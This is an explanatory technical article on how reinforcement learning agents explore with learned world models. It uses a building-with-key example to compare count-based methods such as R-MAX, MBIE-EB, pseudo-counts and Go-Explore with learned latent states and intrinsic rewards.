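# Exploration with learned world models: how a changing state representation shapes what a reinforcement learning agent explores

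## Background: learned states, world models and intrinsic rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (usually a computer program) learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. At each step, the agent acts, receives new sensory input and a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to pick actions) to collect more reward over time. Exploration means trying actions whose outcomes the agent does not yet know. It takes time and gives up reward in the short run, and it leads to more reward later only if the agent looks in useful places.

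In the simplest systems, a designer decides in advance what counts as a place, such as a square on a grid. Many current agents instead learn an internal description of their situation from camera images, along with a model of how that description changes when they act, and use both to decide where to explore. Because the description keeps changing as the agent learns, exploring this way is usually harder than exploring with a fixed map.

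In a small example, an agent moves through a building with a corridor and four rooms. A key lies on the floor of the first room. A screen in the second room shows a new random picture at every step. The third room is empty, and the door to the fourth is locked. The agent has a forward-facing camera and five actions: step forward, turn left, turn right, pick up, and open. It earns a reward of 1 for entering the fourth room and nothing for anything else.

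### States and observations

The standard formal description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $R(s, a)$. "Markov" refers to an assumption: the present state and action settle the probabilities of what comes next, and the earlier history adds nothing. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

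$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, works out a case: with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

In the building, a state in this sense would list the agent's tile and heading, whether it holds the key, whether the door is open, and what the screen shows. If the floor has 100 tiles and we ignore the screen, there are at most 100 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 1,600 states, which makes the problem tiny.

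But the agent receives an observation, here a camera image, instead of this list. The images in the experiments of *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) have 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers. In the building, most of these numbers would describe wall. This situation is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The environment has a hidden state $w_t$ that still follows the transition function, and the agent gets only an observation $o_t$ drawn from $p(o_t \mid w_t)$.

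An image can leave out information the agent needs to choose an action. When the agent stands in front of the locked door, the camera shows the same picture whether or not the agent is carrying the key, but "open" works only with the key. An agent that gives both situations the same state makes an error called aliasing. Murphy gives a similar example, in which an image of a door could come from many different locations, each of which may call for a different action.

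An agent with memory can avoid this problem. In principle, it could keep a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything it has observed and done so far. A belief state is all the agent needs to act optimally, but Murphy calls the exact computation "wildly intractable", so practical agents approximate it. One simple approximation is to treat the last few images as the state, but this fails if the agent picked up the key before the earliest of those images. A recurrent neural network does better because it carries a vector forward from step to step and updates it with each new observation.

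The agent builds its own state from observations using a network called the encoder, whose output is the latent state, or representation. Any useful encoder performs abstraction, which means mapping several distinct situations to one state. This is harmless when the situations behave alike, such as two views of the same wall in slightly different light, but it is called aliasing when they behave differently.

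### World models and the training cycle

A world model lets the agent predict the consequences of an action without taking it. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a narrow sense of the term, which means a learned transition function and a reward predictor, from a broad sense that covers general-purpose simulators. The narrow sense is mostly the relevant one for exploration, with the addition of an encoder that produces the latent state. The transition model then predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.

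The agent has to learn all of this from its own experience, and at the start it has seen very little of the building, so it usually alternates between training and collecting more experience. PlaNet, an agent that Hafner and colleagues built in 2018, is a simple example. It first records a few episodes of random actions in a store called the replay buffer. It then trains its encoder, transition model and reward model for a fixed number of updates on sequences drawn from the buffer. Next, it runs one new episode, using the partly trained model to choose its actions and adding a little random noise to them. It stores that episode in the buffer and goes back to training.

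Agents differ in how they use the model to choose actions. PlaNet has no policy network. At every step it searches through candidate action sequences, uses the model to predict the reward of each, and carries out the first action of the best plan it finds. Dreamer, a later family of agents from the same line of work, trains a policy instead. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third generation of Dreamer, which takes latent states from replayed experience and runs the world model forward from them for 16 steps under the current policy. It then uses the predicted rewards to improve the policy. Such a sequence of latent states, which the model produces without any action in the environment, is called an imagined rollout.

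Learned world models are attractive because they can reduce how much real experience an agent needs. PlaNet used on average 200 times less interaction with the environment than the model-free algorithms it was compared with (those that learn a policy without learning a transition model), and took a similar amount of computing time.

The weakness is that a model learns only about the parts of the building that its data cover. If the agent never picks up the key in early episodes, imagined rollouts cannot be relied on to show what the key does. More planning inside the model will not help until something leads the agent to pick up the key.

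### The recurrent state-space model

Dreamer's world model is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which first appeared in PlaNet. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) still describes the RSSM as a dominant architecture for model-based learning from images.

Its latent state has two parts. The vector $h_t$ is a deterministic memory that a recurrent network computes from what came before. The model samples the stochastic vector $z_t$ from a distribution. One step goes as follows.

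$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \qquad \text{(memory)}$$
$$\hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t) \qquad \text{(prior)}$$
$$z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \qquad \text{(posterior)}$$

When the agent turns from the corridor into the room with the screen, the network first computes the new memory $h_t$ from the old memory, the old $z$ and the action "turn left". It then computes the prior, which predicts $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, without the new image. A well-trained prior would predict the walls with high confidence but spread its probability thinly over the possible pictures on the screen. The encoder then uses the new image to correct this prediction, which gives the posterior. The other components (the policy, the reward predictor and the decoder that reconstructs the image) use both $h_t$ and $z_t$. An imagined rollout has no images, so the model samples $z_t$ from the prior and feeds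 it into the next step.

Hafner and colleagues compared the combined design with purely deterministic and purely stochastic models and found both parts crucial for planning. A purely deterministic model can represent only one future at a time, and a planner easily exploits its mistakes. A purely stochastic model randomly samples its whole state again at each step, so it has trouble retaining information such as the fact that the agent picked up a key forty steps ago.

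Training combines three losses. The prediction loss pushes the latent state to contain enough information to reconstruct the image and predict the reward. The dynamics loss and the representation loss both measure the gap between posterior and prior, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The dynamics loss moves the prior towards the posterior, so that the model learns to predict the latent state. The representation loss moves the posterior towards the prior, which makes the latent state easier to predict. Dreamer gives the dynamics loss a weight of 1 and the representation loss a weight of 0.1. It switches both off once the gap falls below a small threshold, because otherwise training could settle on a latent state that is trivial to predict and contains no information about the image.

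An RSSM can reduce the surprise of a transition by learning to predict it. The representation loss matters for exploration because it also lets the model reduce surprise by changing the latent state so that there is less to predict.

### Intrinsic reward

In the building, the agent gets no reward until it has fetched the key, carried it to the right door, opened the door and walked through. Suppose this takes 20 actions and only one sequence works. An agent that picks among its five actions at random then succeeds once in $5^{20}$ attempts, or about once in 95 trillion. The real odds are better because many routes lead to the door, but random action is still a poor way to find sparse rewards.

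Standard Dreamer explores in a similar way. Its training objective includes a small bonus for keeping the policy random, but nothing that specifically favours unfamiliar situations. This can be enough. Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer learned from scratch to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft*, a task with sparse rewards and long time horizons. A separate drive to explore is therefore an addition that someone has to design, and an agent with a world model does not strictly need one.

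The usual addition is an intrinsic reward, a reward that the agent computes for itself, for novelty or for what its model does not yet know. The agent then learns from the sum

$$r = r_{\text{ext}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{int}}$$

where $r_{\text{ext}}$ is the external reward from the environment and $\lambda$ sets how much exploration is worth. With $\lambda$ too small, the agent in the building may never get as far as the key. With $\lambda$ too large, it may go on inspecting rooms after it has learned how to open the door. Setting $r_{\text{ext}}$ to zero gives an agent that only explores. The intrinsic term itself can be as simple as a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits to a state, or it can come from the errors or the uncertainty of the world model.

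The idea goes back to 1990, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a controller in proportion to its world model's prediction errors, so that it would seek out what the model could not yet predict and grow "bored" with the rest. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, changed the reward to the improvement in the model's predictions, because a controller rewarded for errors will keep seeking out whatever is random. In a partly random test world of 100 states, the new controller reduced the model's error up to ten times faster than random search. The 1991 paper also contains a precedent for the sum above, and Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, gives the sum as one way to combine the two rewards.

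### The coin and the unopened box

The trouble with randomness comes from confusing aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. More experience removes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment.

A fair coin is the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, because an observer who has seen a thousand tosses still cannot predict the next one. Uncertainty about what is in an unopened box is epistemic, because the contents are already fixed and one look reveals them. Many real situations mix the two. If the coin might be bent, for example, the first tosses give information about its probability of heads. If every probability of heads is considered equally likely at first, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.29. It falls to about 0.05 after 100 tosses split evenly between heads and tails, and to about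 0.005 after 10,000, but the next toss remains as uncertain as it was at the start.

An agent can make large prediction errors both on a screen that flickers at random and on a room behind a locked door, which is unpredictable only because the agent hasn't seen inside. The size of the error alone does not distinguish the two cases. *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review, raises this objection to curiosity-driven agents that rely on prediction error, and cites using several models instead of one as a way to limit the problem.

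That remedy trains several transition models on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and compares their predictions. After enough time in front of the screen, the models should all predict the same spread of pictures. They have no data about the room behind the door, so their predictions about it depend largely on their starting weights and differ. This difference, called ensemble disagreement, is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Berger and colleagues use five such models in their experiments on the RSSM. The estimate assumes that the models have enough data and capacity to agree about the screen, but they may lack both for a long time early in training.

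### The loop

Ensemble disagreement also depends on the encoder. In an agent with a learned world model, the transition models predict latent states, so their predictions cannot disagree about anything the encoder leaves out.

Any measure of novelty or surprise depends on how states are represented. *EMI* (2018), which proposes an exploration method, states that measuring surprise requires a representation in which functionally similar states are close together and functionally distinct ones are far apart. The agent has to learn such a representation from the data it collects by exploring. *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes a mutual dependence, in which a useful representation requires diverse experience and effective exploration requires a coherent representation. *A Free Lunch from the Noise* (2021) identifies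 the same dependence as an obstacle to both designing practical algorithms and analysing them. All three papers raise the problem to motivate a method, so they are better evidence that the dependence exists than of how much harm it does.

Spelled out, the representation determines the intrinsic reward, the intrinsic reward determines which data the agent collects, and the data change the representation.

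In the building, the loop can help or hinder exploration. Suppose the agent mostly bumps around the corridor in the first episodes. Seen from a distance, the key fills perhaps 20 of the 4,096 pixels in an image, so omitting it adds almost nothing to the encoder's reconstruction error. The latent state may then be the same before and after the agent picks the key up. If so, picking it up earns no intrinsic reward, the agent has no reason to do it again, and the replay buffer gains little of the experience that would have made the encoder represent the key. Meanwhile, the screen may fill half the image whenever the agent faces it, and the encoder will use much of its capacity to represent random pictures.

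If the encoder does register the key, holding it leads to latent states that the agent has hardly visited, so the intrinsic reward goes up. The agent then carries the key around and tries it on things, including the door. The formula for the intrinsic reward can be the same whether or not the encoder registers the key.

Learned states are also subject to representation drift. As the encoder trains, it maps the same observation to a different latent state, so the intrinsic reward for the same transition can change for reasons unrelated to how well the agent knows it. A designer can avoid this by defining the state by hand, for instance as tile, heading and whether the agent holds the key. New data then still change the agent's estimates of what is novel, but not the states.

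## Exploring with hand-crafted states

When a designer fixes the states before training, an agent can measure novelty by counting. It keeps a table with one entry for each state-action pair (a state and an action available in it) and adds 1 to the entry whenever it takes that action in that state. The building has 1,600 states if we ignore the screen, so with five actions the table has 8,000 entries. A past visit stays in the same entry no matter what the agent learns later. Much of the classical theory of exploration covers this case.

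### R-MAX

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) explores without a separate intrinsic reward. The agent always follows the best plan under its current model, but the model starts out optimistic and assigns the highest possible reward to every action in every state. As the agent tries actions, it replaces these initial estimates with what it observes, so the best plan tends to lead towards actions it has not tried yet.

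Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, give a version that is easy to write down. Let $n(s,a)$ be the count for a pair, and let all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent picks the action with the highest value $Q$, where

$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} \hat{R}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q(s',a') & \text{if } n(s,a) \ge m \\ 1/(1-\gamma) & \text{if } n(s,a) < m \end{cases}$$

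Here $\hat{R}$ is the average reward the agent has seen for the pair, and $\hat{T}$ is the share of tries that led to each next state. The value $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the discounted return from earning 1 at every step forever, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. A pair counts as unknown until the agent has tried it $m$ times. After that it is known, and the agent ignores further data about it.

In the building, this agent would try "pick up" on every bare tile, facing in every direction. This is slow, but the agent cannot miss the key. If the environment is deterministic, one try per state-action pair is enough. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) gives a simple bound of $S \times A \times T$ steps for this case, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the number of steps per episode. The bound holds because each episode either includes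 a pair the agent has never tried or is already optimal. With episodes of 50 steps, the building takes at most 1,600 × 5 × 50 = 400,000 steps.

If actions have random outcomes, $m$ has to be larger, and the value given by the theory is extremely conservative. The original paper requires at least $(4NTR_{\max}/\epsilon)^3$ visits before a pair becomes known, where $N$ is the number of states, $T$ is roughly the time a good policy needs for its average reward to settle, and $\epsilon$ is the error we accept. With $N = 1{,}600$, $T = 50$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and a loose $\epsilon$ of 0.1, that is about $3 \times 10^{19}$ visits per pair. In practice, people use a much smaller $m$ and give up the formal guarantee.

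### MBIE-EB

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the sharp threshold with a reward that fades. Their algorithm, MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus), computes its values from

$$Q(s,a) = \hat{R}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

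The last term is an intrinsic reward, and the constant $\beta$ scales it. The term uses a square root because the error in an average of $n$ independent samples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Four times as many visits halve the error, so they should also halve the reward for going back.

MBIE-EB differs from R-MAX most clearly in a problem with a single state and several actions, like a row of slot machines. R-MAX plays every machine $m$ times, however badly it pays, while MBIE-EB stops playing a machine as soon as its average payout plus intrinsic reward falls below that of another machine. Strehl and Littman use this case to argue that their approach needs provably less experience on some problems, although its general worst-case bound is no better than R-MAX's.

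For the guarantee to hold, $\beta$ must equal $\sqrt{\ln(2SAm/\delta)/2}\,/(1-\gamma)$, where $\delta$ is the probability of failure we accept. In the building, with $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $m = 1{,}000$, $\beta$ is about 313. Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare (2018), in *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction*, note that experimenters have used values from 0.01 to 0.05. So in practice, people use the form of intrinsic reward given by the theory but set its size by trial and error.

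### Why the exploration ends

Both algorithms guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent's policy is within $\epsilon$ of optimal at all but a limited number of steps, which is polynomial in $S$, $A$, $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The guarantee doesn't limit when the poor steps happen. An agent that first reaches a remote wing of the building after a million steps will make its mistakes there then.

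Because the agent is optimistic about whatever it has rarely tried, its estimate of the best achievable value is, with high probability, at least the true value. If its current plan is very unlikely to reach an unknown state-action pair within the next few hundred steps, the plan stays among pairs that the agent has already modelled accurately. The plan's real value is then close to its estimated value, which is no lower than the optimum, so the agent is already behaving nearly optimally. Otherwise, the agent will probably soon reach an unknown pair and add to its count. This can happen at most $m$ times per pair, or $mSA$ times in all, before every pair is known.

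Ignoring logarithmic factors, the resulting bound for both algorithms is

$$\frac{S^2 A}{\epsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^6}$$

The bound grows with the square of the number of states because the agent has to estimate, for each of the $SA$ state-action pairs, the probability of each of $S$ next states. In *Model-based reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2010) modified R-MAX slightly and got a bound that grows only linearly with $S$. The bound can't get much better than that, since Strehl and colleagues prove that in the worst case any algorithm needs a number of steps at least proportional to $SA$. So a designer who wants fast exploration in the worst case has to keep the number of states small.

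The original paper also makes the easily missed assumption that the agent always recognises which state it is in. This is trivial when the states are squares in a grid, but it is most of the difficulty when the agent sees through a camera.

The intrinsic reward changes even when the states are fixed. Under $\beta/\sqrt{n}$, the same step earns $\beta$ the first time and $0.1\beta$ the hundredth time. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) points out that this reward is non-stationary, and that an agent that cannot observe its own counts cannot predict how the reward will change. MBIE-EB handles this by replanning whenever its model changes, but a neural network that learns its policy gradually can lag behind. With fixed states, though, the reward for a step changes only because the agent has taken that step before.

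### Turning images into countable states

Visit counts are useful only if states repeat. Two camera images from the same tile may differ by a little noise, so if every distinct image were a state, almost every count would be 1. The designer therefore needs a rule that gives many images the same state, or at least lets them share a count. Three such rules became well known through *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1980s Atari game in which, as in the building, the player must fetch a key to open a door. Most wrong moves on the way to the key are fatal.

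Tang and colleagues (2017), in *#Exploration*, used a hash function, which turns an image into a short code. Their static version, SimHash, computes

$$\phi(o) = \mathrm{sgn}(A\, g(o))$$

where $g(o)$ is the image as a vector, with or without preprocessing, and $A$ is a matrix with $k$ rows of random numbers. The agent draws $A$ once and never changes it. Only the signs of the $k$ results survive, so each image gets a code of $k$ bits, and the agent counts visits to codes. Two images whose vectors lie at an angle $\theta$ agree on any given bit with probability $1 - \theta/\pi$, so similar images tend to get the same code.

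But "similar" here means similar in pixels. If we treat the image from the building as a vector of 4,096 grey values, and assume that each changed pixel changes by about the image's typical brightness, then picking up the key changes 20 pixels and turns the vector by about 4 degrees. With 16 bits, the code stays the same 70% of the time, so the agent would most likely miss the event. A new picture on the screen, filling half the image, turns the vector by about 41 degrees, and the code stays the same only 1.5% of the time. With 256 bits, the agent would almost always notice the missing key, but it would also get a new code for nearly every slight change of view.

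On *Montezuma's Revenge*, SimHash on raw pixels scored 0, the same as the learning algorithm without it. When Tang and colleagues first averaged the colours within blocks of the picture, a preprocessing step they designed by hand, the average score rose to 238. (They also tried learning the code, which gives up the fixed state.)

Bellemare and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, got round the need to sort images into states. They trained a density model, which assigns a probability to an image, on everything the agent had seen. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an image just before the model trains on it once more, and $\rho'$ the probability just after. If these numbers came from an ordinary table of counts, with $\hat{N}$ earlier sightings among $\hat{n}$ in total, they would satisfy

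$$\rho = \frac{\hat{N}}{\hat{n}}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat{N}+1}{\hat{n}+1}$$

Solving for $\hat{N}$ gives the pseudo-count

$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

If seeing an image once more raises its predicted probability from 0.010 to 0.011, the pseudo-count is about 10. If the probability rises to 0.020 instead, the pseudo-count is about 1, because a larger rise means the model had learned less about the image. The agent then receives an intrinsic reward of roughly $\beta/\sqrt{\hat{N}}$. The probabilities change with training, but the designer still fixes the model's input. Bellemare and colleagues shrank each frame to 42 × 42 pixels in eight shades of grey and predicted each pixel from its neighbours. After 50 million frames of *Montezuma's Revenge*, their agent had reached 15 rooms, compared with 2 without the intrinsic reward. Its average score after 100 million frames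 was 3,439.

Go-Explore (Ecoffet et al., 2019) uses a much cruder description. It shrinks each frame to 11 × 8 pixels with about eight levels of grey and calls the result a cell. The algorithm keeps an archive of every cell it reaches, with a way back to each. It picks a cell from the archive, preferring those it has rarely visited, returns there by restoring a saved game state, and takes random actions. Once the search has found a high-scoring route, a second phase trains a policy to follow it reliably. With these cells, Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

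The same team also tried cells that list the player's position, the room, the level and the keys the player holds. With those, the average rose to over 650,000. The designers' knowledge also influenced which cells the algorithm returned to, so the cells may not explain the whole gap. Still, it is hard to find a clearer case of what a good hand-crafted state is worth. Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober (2026), in *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, turn the same fact into a criticism, since Go-Explore depends on heuristics that someone has to work out for each domain. (A later version of the algorithm recomputes its cells as it goes.)

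In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual Atari set, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, without hand-made cells. It scored about 9,400 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, well below Go-Explore, but it had to play each game from the start rather than restore saved states.

### Hashed frames in 2025 and 2026

Sotirchos and colleagues still use fixed, discrete states and count the agent's visits to each one. They score a state's familiarity after $N$ visits as $N/(N+1)$, which is 0.5 after one visit and 0.9 after nine. They use these scores to choose subgoals at the edge of what the agent knows.

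*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) presents an explorer that learns neither a model nor a policy. It plays ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The explorer hashes each 64 × 64 frame and treats the hash as the state. It builds a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are the actions it has tried. In each state it picks an untested action, and if none is left it takes the shortest known path to a state that has one. This is close to R-MAX with $m = 1$, without the rewards, and it works because the same action in the same state of these games always has the same result.

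Each frame has a status bar showing the number of steps remaining, which changes as the agent acts. If the hash included the bar, the explorer could hardly ever return to a state it had seen, so it detects probable status bars and masks them before hashing. Some of the games let the player click on any of 4,096 pixels. To reduce the number of actions, the explorer clicks on single-colour regions instead, starting with those that look most like buttons.

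With 4,000 interactions per game, the explorer solved 19 levels across six games, while random play solved 9. In full eight-hour runs, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels. A language-model agent built on GPT-4.1 solved 5 levels in the three private games, one fewer than random play, though this result is from 2025, and the model was not new at the time. In the official run, the explorer solved 12 private levels, compared with 16 in the paper's own run, because a bug made it repeat actions that reset the game. It still came third. The first-place entry used learning.

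Rudakov and colleagues report that the method makes little progress when a level has too many states, and that it would fail if outcomes were random or if the frame left out important information. At least one of the games hides information in its last level.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also uses hashed states. It describes building a graph of each level to estimate how often random play would solve it. In one level's graph, three states repeat because the player has three lives. Presumably the hash includes the number of lives left, so the same board is a different state with two lives than with three. This doesn't harm the estimate, but an agent that counted visits to these states would treat the whole board as new after every death.

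### The key and the hall

The opposite mistake, merging states that ought to be separate, is usually worse. Suppose the agent in the building has been in the hall (the corridor between the rooms) 100 times before it finds the key, and suppose its hand-crafted state records position but not what the agent is carrying. "In the hall with the key" and "in the hall without it" are then one state with a count of 100. When the agent first walks into the hall with the key, it earns

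$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.1\beta$$

If the two situations were separate states, the count would be 1 and the agent would earn $\beta$, ten times as much.

Merging the states also hurts exploration beyond the hall. Picking up the key makes all 400 combinations of tile and heading new again if the states are separate, but if they are merged, touring the building with the key earns almost nothing, and the agent may well drift back to the tiles it has visited least.

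R-MAX would fail outright here. Suppose $m$ is 50 and the agent tries "open" at the locked door 50 times before it has the key. The state-action pair is now known, the estimated chance that the door opens is zero, and the agent ignores any later evidence. It therefore has no reason to try "open" again once it has the key.

Adding the key to the state doubles the number of states, which multiplies the bound for R-MAX by four. Adding the picture on the screen would make the bound too large to be useful. So the designer has to know which details matter before the agent has explored anything, which is hard in an unfamiliar environment.

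### Exploring too much or too little

Most real abstractions fall between a perfect one and one that omits the key. Ali Taïga and colleagues analyze MBIE-EB when it counts visits to groups of similar states. States in a group may differ by at most $\eta$ in their rewards and in their probabilities of moving to every other group. The agent's policy then falls short of the optimum by at most $3g(\eta)$ at all but a limited number of steps, where $g$ is a function that is zero at $\eta = 0$ and grows with $\eta$. The number of steps with a larger shortfall depends on the number of groups instead of the number of states, so coarser groups speed up exploration, but they also make the final policy worse.

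This is a sensible trade when $\eta$ is small. It fails for the key, because "open" always works in one of the merged states and never in the other. The difference is 1, the largest possible, so the guarantee provides no useful bound.

Pseudo-counts can also differ from the true number of times the agent has visited a group. If they are too low, the intrinsic reward stays high for too long and the agent over-explores. This is a fairly mild problem, because a reward $\sqrt{p}$ times too large multiplies the bound on the number of poor steps by $p$. If the pseudo-counts are too high, the reward fades before the agent has learned enough, so it under-explores and may never find the good policy. A larger $\beta$ protects against this. For example, if the pseudo-counts always lie between half and twice the true counts, multiplying $\beta$ by $\sqrt{2}$ is enough, though the agent may then over-explore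 by a factor of at most 4.

A density model that generalises tends to overestimate how often the agent has visited a state, so the agent gets too little reward for reaching new ones. For example, a model might spread a room's probability evenly over its ten states. If 90 of the agent's 100 visits so far were to this room, each state has probability 0.09, and one more visit to the room raises it only to about 0.0901. The formula then gives a pseudo-count of about 827 for every state in the room, even one that the agent has never entered. The intrinsic reward there is $0.035\beta$. The true count for the whole room would give $0.105\beta$, and a first visit to a separately counted state would receive a reward of $\beta$.

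Ali Taïga and colleagues derive a corrected pseudo-count, which requires updating the density model twice per step. But they saw no significant difference between the corrected and original versions in their experiment, so the mathematical case for over-counting is stronger than the evidence that it causes problems in practice.

That experiment used a grid of nine rooms with a reward in the far corner. An agent with room-level pseudo-counts earned more than ordinary MBIE-EB during the first 10,000 steps because it did not inspect every tile. However, its intrinsic reward only encouraged it to change rooms, so it relied on a high rate of random actions to find its way through each one. In some settings it failed completely.

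### Transitions that depend on the route

Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a subtler problem that affects the model instead of the counts. The usual proofs for algorithms like R-MAX treat the outcomes of trying an action in a state as independent samples, like tosses of one coin, but this can be false under an abstraction.

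Their counterexample has four states and a single action. States 1 and 2 both look like A to the agent, while state 3 looks like B and state 4 looks like C. From state 1, the agent moves to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4. From state 2, these probabilities are reversed. B always leads back to state 1, and C to state 2.

An agent that starts in state 1 goes to B first with probability 0.6. If it goes to B, it returns to state 1, where the chance of B is again 0.6. If it goes to C, it returns to state 2, where the chance of B is 0.4. Overall, the second move from A leads to B with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the two moves were independent, the agent would go to B both times with probability 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312, but the actual probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. What happens after A depends on how the agent got there, and A does not include that information.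 Similarly, whether "open" works on the door in the building depends on whether the agent came by way of the key.

Starre and colleagues repair the proof with a weaker requirement than independence, which is that each new sampling error averages zero given everything that has happened so far. This lets them use a different inequality (Azuma's), which needs more samples for the same accuracy. With enough data the agent's model does become accurate, but only about a weighted average over the merged states, where each state's weight is the share of tries that the agent happened to make from it. An agent that tried the door 99 times without the key and once with it would correctly conclude that "open" works 1% of the time overall, although that is not the success rate either with the key or without it.

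R-MAX then keeps a reduced guarantee. In a number of steps polynomial in the number of abstract states, the agent comes within $2\epsilon + 3g$ of the best achievable return, where

$$g = T\eta_R + \frac{T(T-1)}{2}\,\eta_T\,|\bar{S}|$$

Here $\eta_R$ and $\eta_T$ are the largest differences in reward and in transition probability between merged states, $|\bar{S}|$ is the number of abstract states, and $T$ is again the time in which a good policy's return settles. The $2\epsilon$ term was there before, and the abstraction adds the $3g$ term.

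With $T = 50$, 800 abstract states and no difference in reward, $g$ stays below 0.1 only if the transition probabilities of merged states differ by no more than about one in ten million. Real agents surely tolerate much larger differences, because worst-case bounds are pessimistic. But the guarantee covers only abstractions that are almost exact, and Starre and colleagues assume that the agent receives such an abstraction before it starts to learn.

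## Choosing what the learned state keeps

An agent that learns from images has to learn its abstraction, and the loss that trains the encoder largely determines which details that abstraction keeps.

Most intrinsic rewards, including ensemble disagreement, are functions of latent states and actions, $r_{\text{int}}(z_t, a_t, z_{t+1})$, so they cannot reward an agent for exploring differences that its encoder discards.

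### What an abstraction can preserve

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts abstractions into five types by what they preserve. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) restates the types and the main results. The table covers planning on the abstract states and Q-learning, which learns the values of actions from experience. The definitions get looser from top to bottom.

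| Type | Two states may be merged only if they share | Does planning give an optimal policy? | Does Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\phi_{\text{model}}$ | rewards and probabilities of each next abstract state, for every action | yes | yes |
| $\phi_{Q^\pi}$ | the value of every action under every policy | yes | yes |
| $\phi_{Q^*}$ | the value of every action under the best policy | yes | yes |
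| $\phi_{a^*}$ | the best action and its value | yes | yes, though the values may never settle |
| $\phi_{\pi^*}$ | the best action | not always | not always |

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the differences with a grid world whose state also includes a colour and a counter. The penalty for raising the colour grows with the current colour, and the best policy never raises it. $\phi_{Q^*}$ keeps the colour because it affects the value of a bad action. $\phi_{a^*}$ drops the colour and keeps the position. $\phi_{\pi^*}$ keeps only the horizontal coordinate, and planning with it gives a bad policy. An agent that explored with $\phi_{a^*}$ would receive a penalty of 1 for raising the colour on one occasion and 50 on another, and could not find out why.

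$\phi_{\pi^*}$ is even worse for exploration. At its coarsest, it gives the building at most five abstract states, one for each action that can be best. An agent that counted visits to these states would learn almost nothing about where it had been.

The bigger problem is that all five definitions depend on reward. Until the agent has entered the fourth room, every reward in its data is zero. A single abstract state for the whole building then fits the data under all five definitions, including $\phi_{\text{model}}$, since every reward is the same and every action leads back to the same abstract state. The definitions describe what an agent can safely forget once it knows the task. Walsh and colleagues call the time needed to discover $\phi_{Q^*}$ or $\phi_{a^*}$ "daunting", because the agent must first work out the optimal values. They accept this delay because they want to reuse the abstraction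 on later tasks.

Exact definitions are also of little use when no two situations are exactly alike, so *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) uses approximate ones. In practice, designers choose a loss that needs little or no reward and hope that it keeps the details that matter.

### Reconstructing the image

The most common choice is to train the encoder $E$ together with a decoder $D$ that rebuilds the image from the latent state:

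$$L = \|o_t - D(E(o_t))\|^2$$

This loss works from the first episode, because every image is its own training target. It trains the latent state to keep whatever covers many pixels or contrasts strongly with its surroundings, so in the building the state is more likely to keep the screen than the key. An agent that looks for novelty in this state will tend to seek large visual changes, like close-ups of new walls, and may ignore the key.

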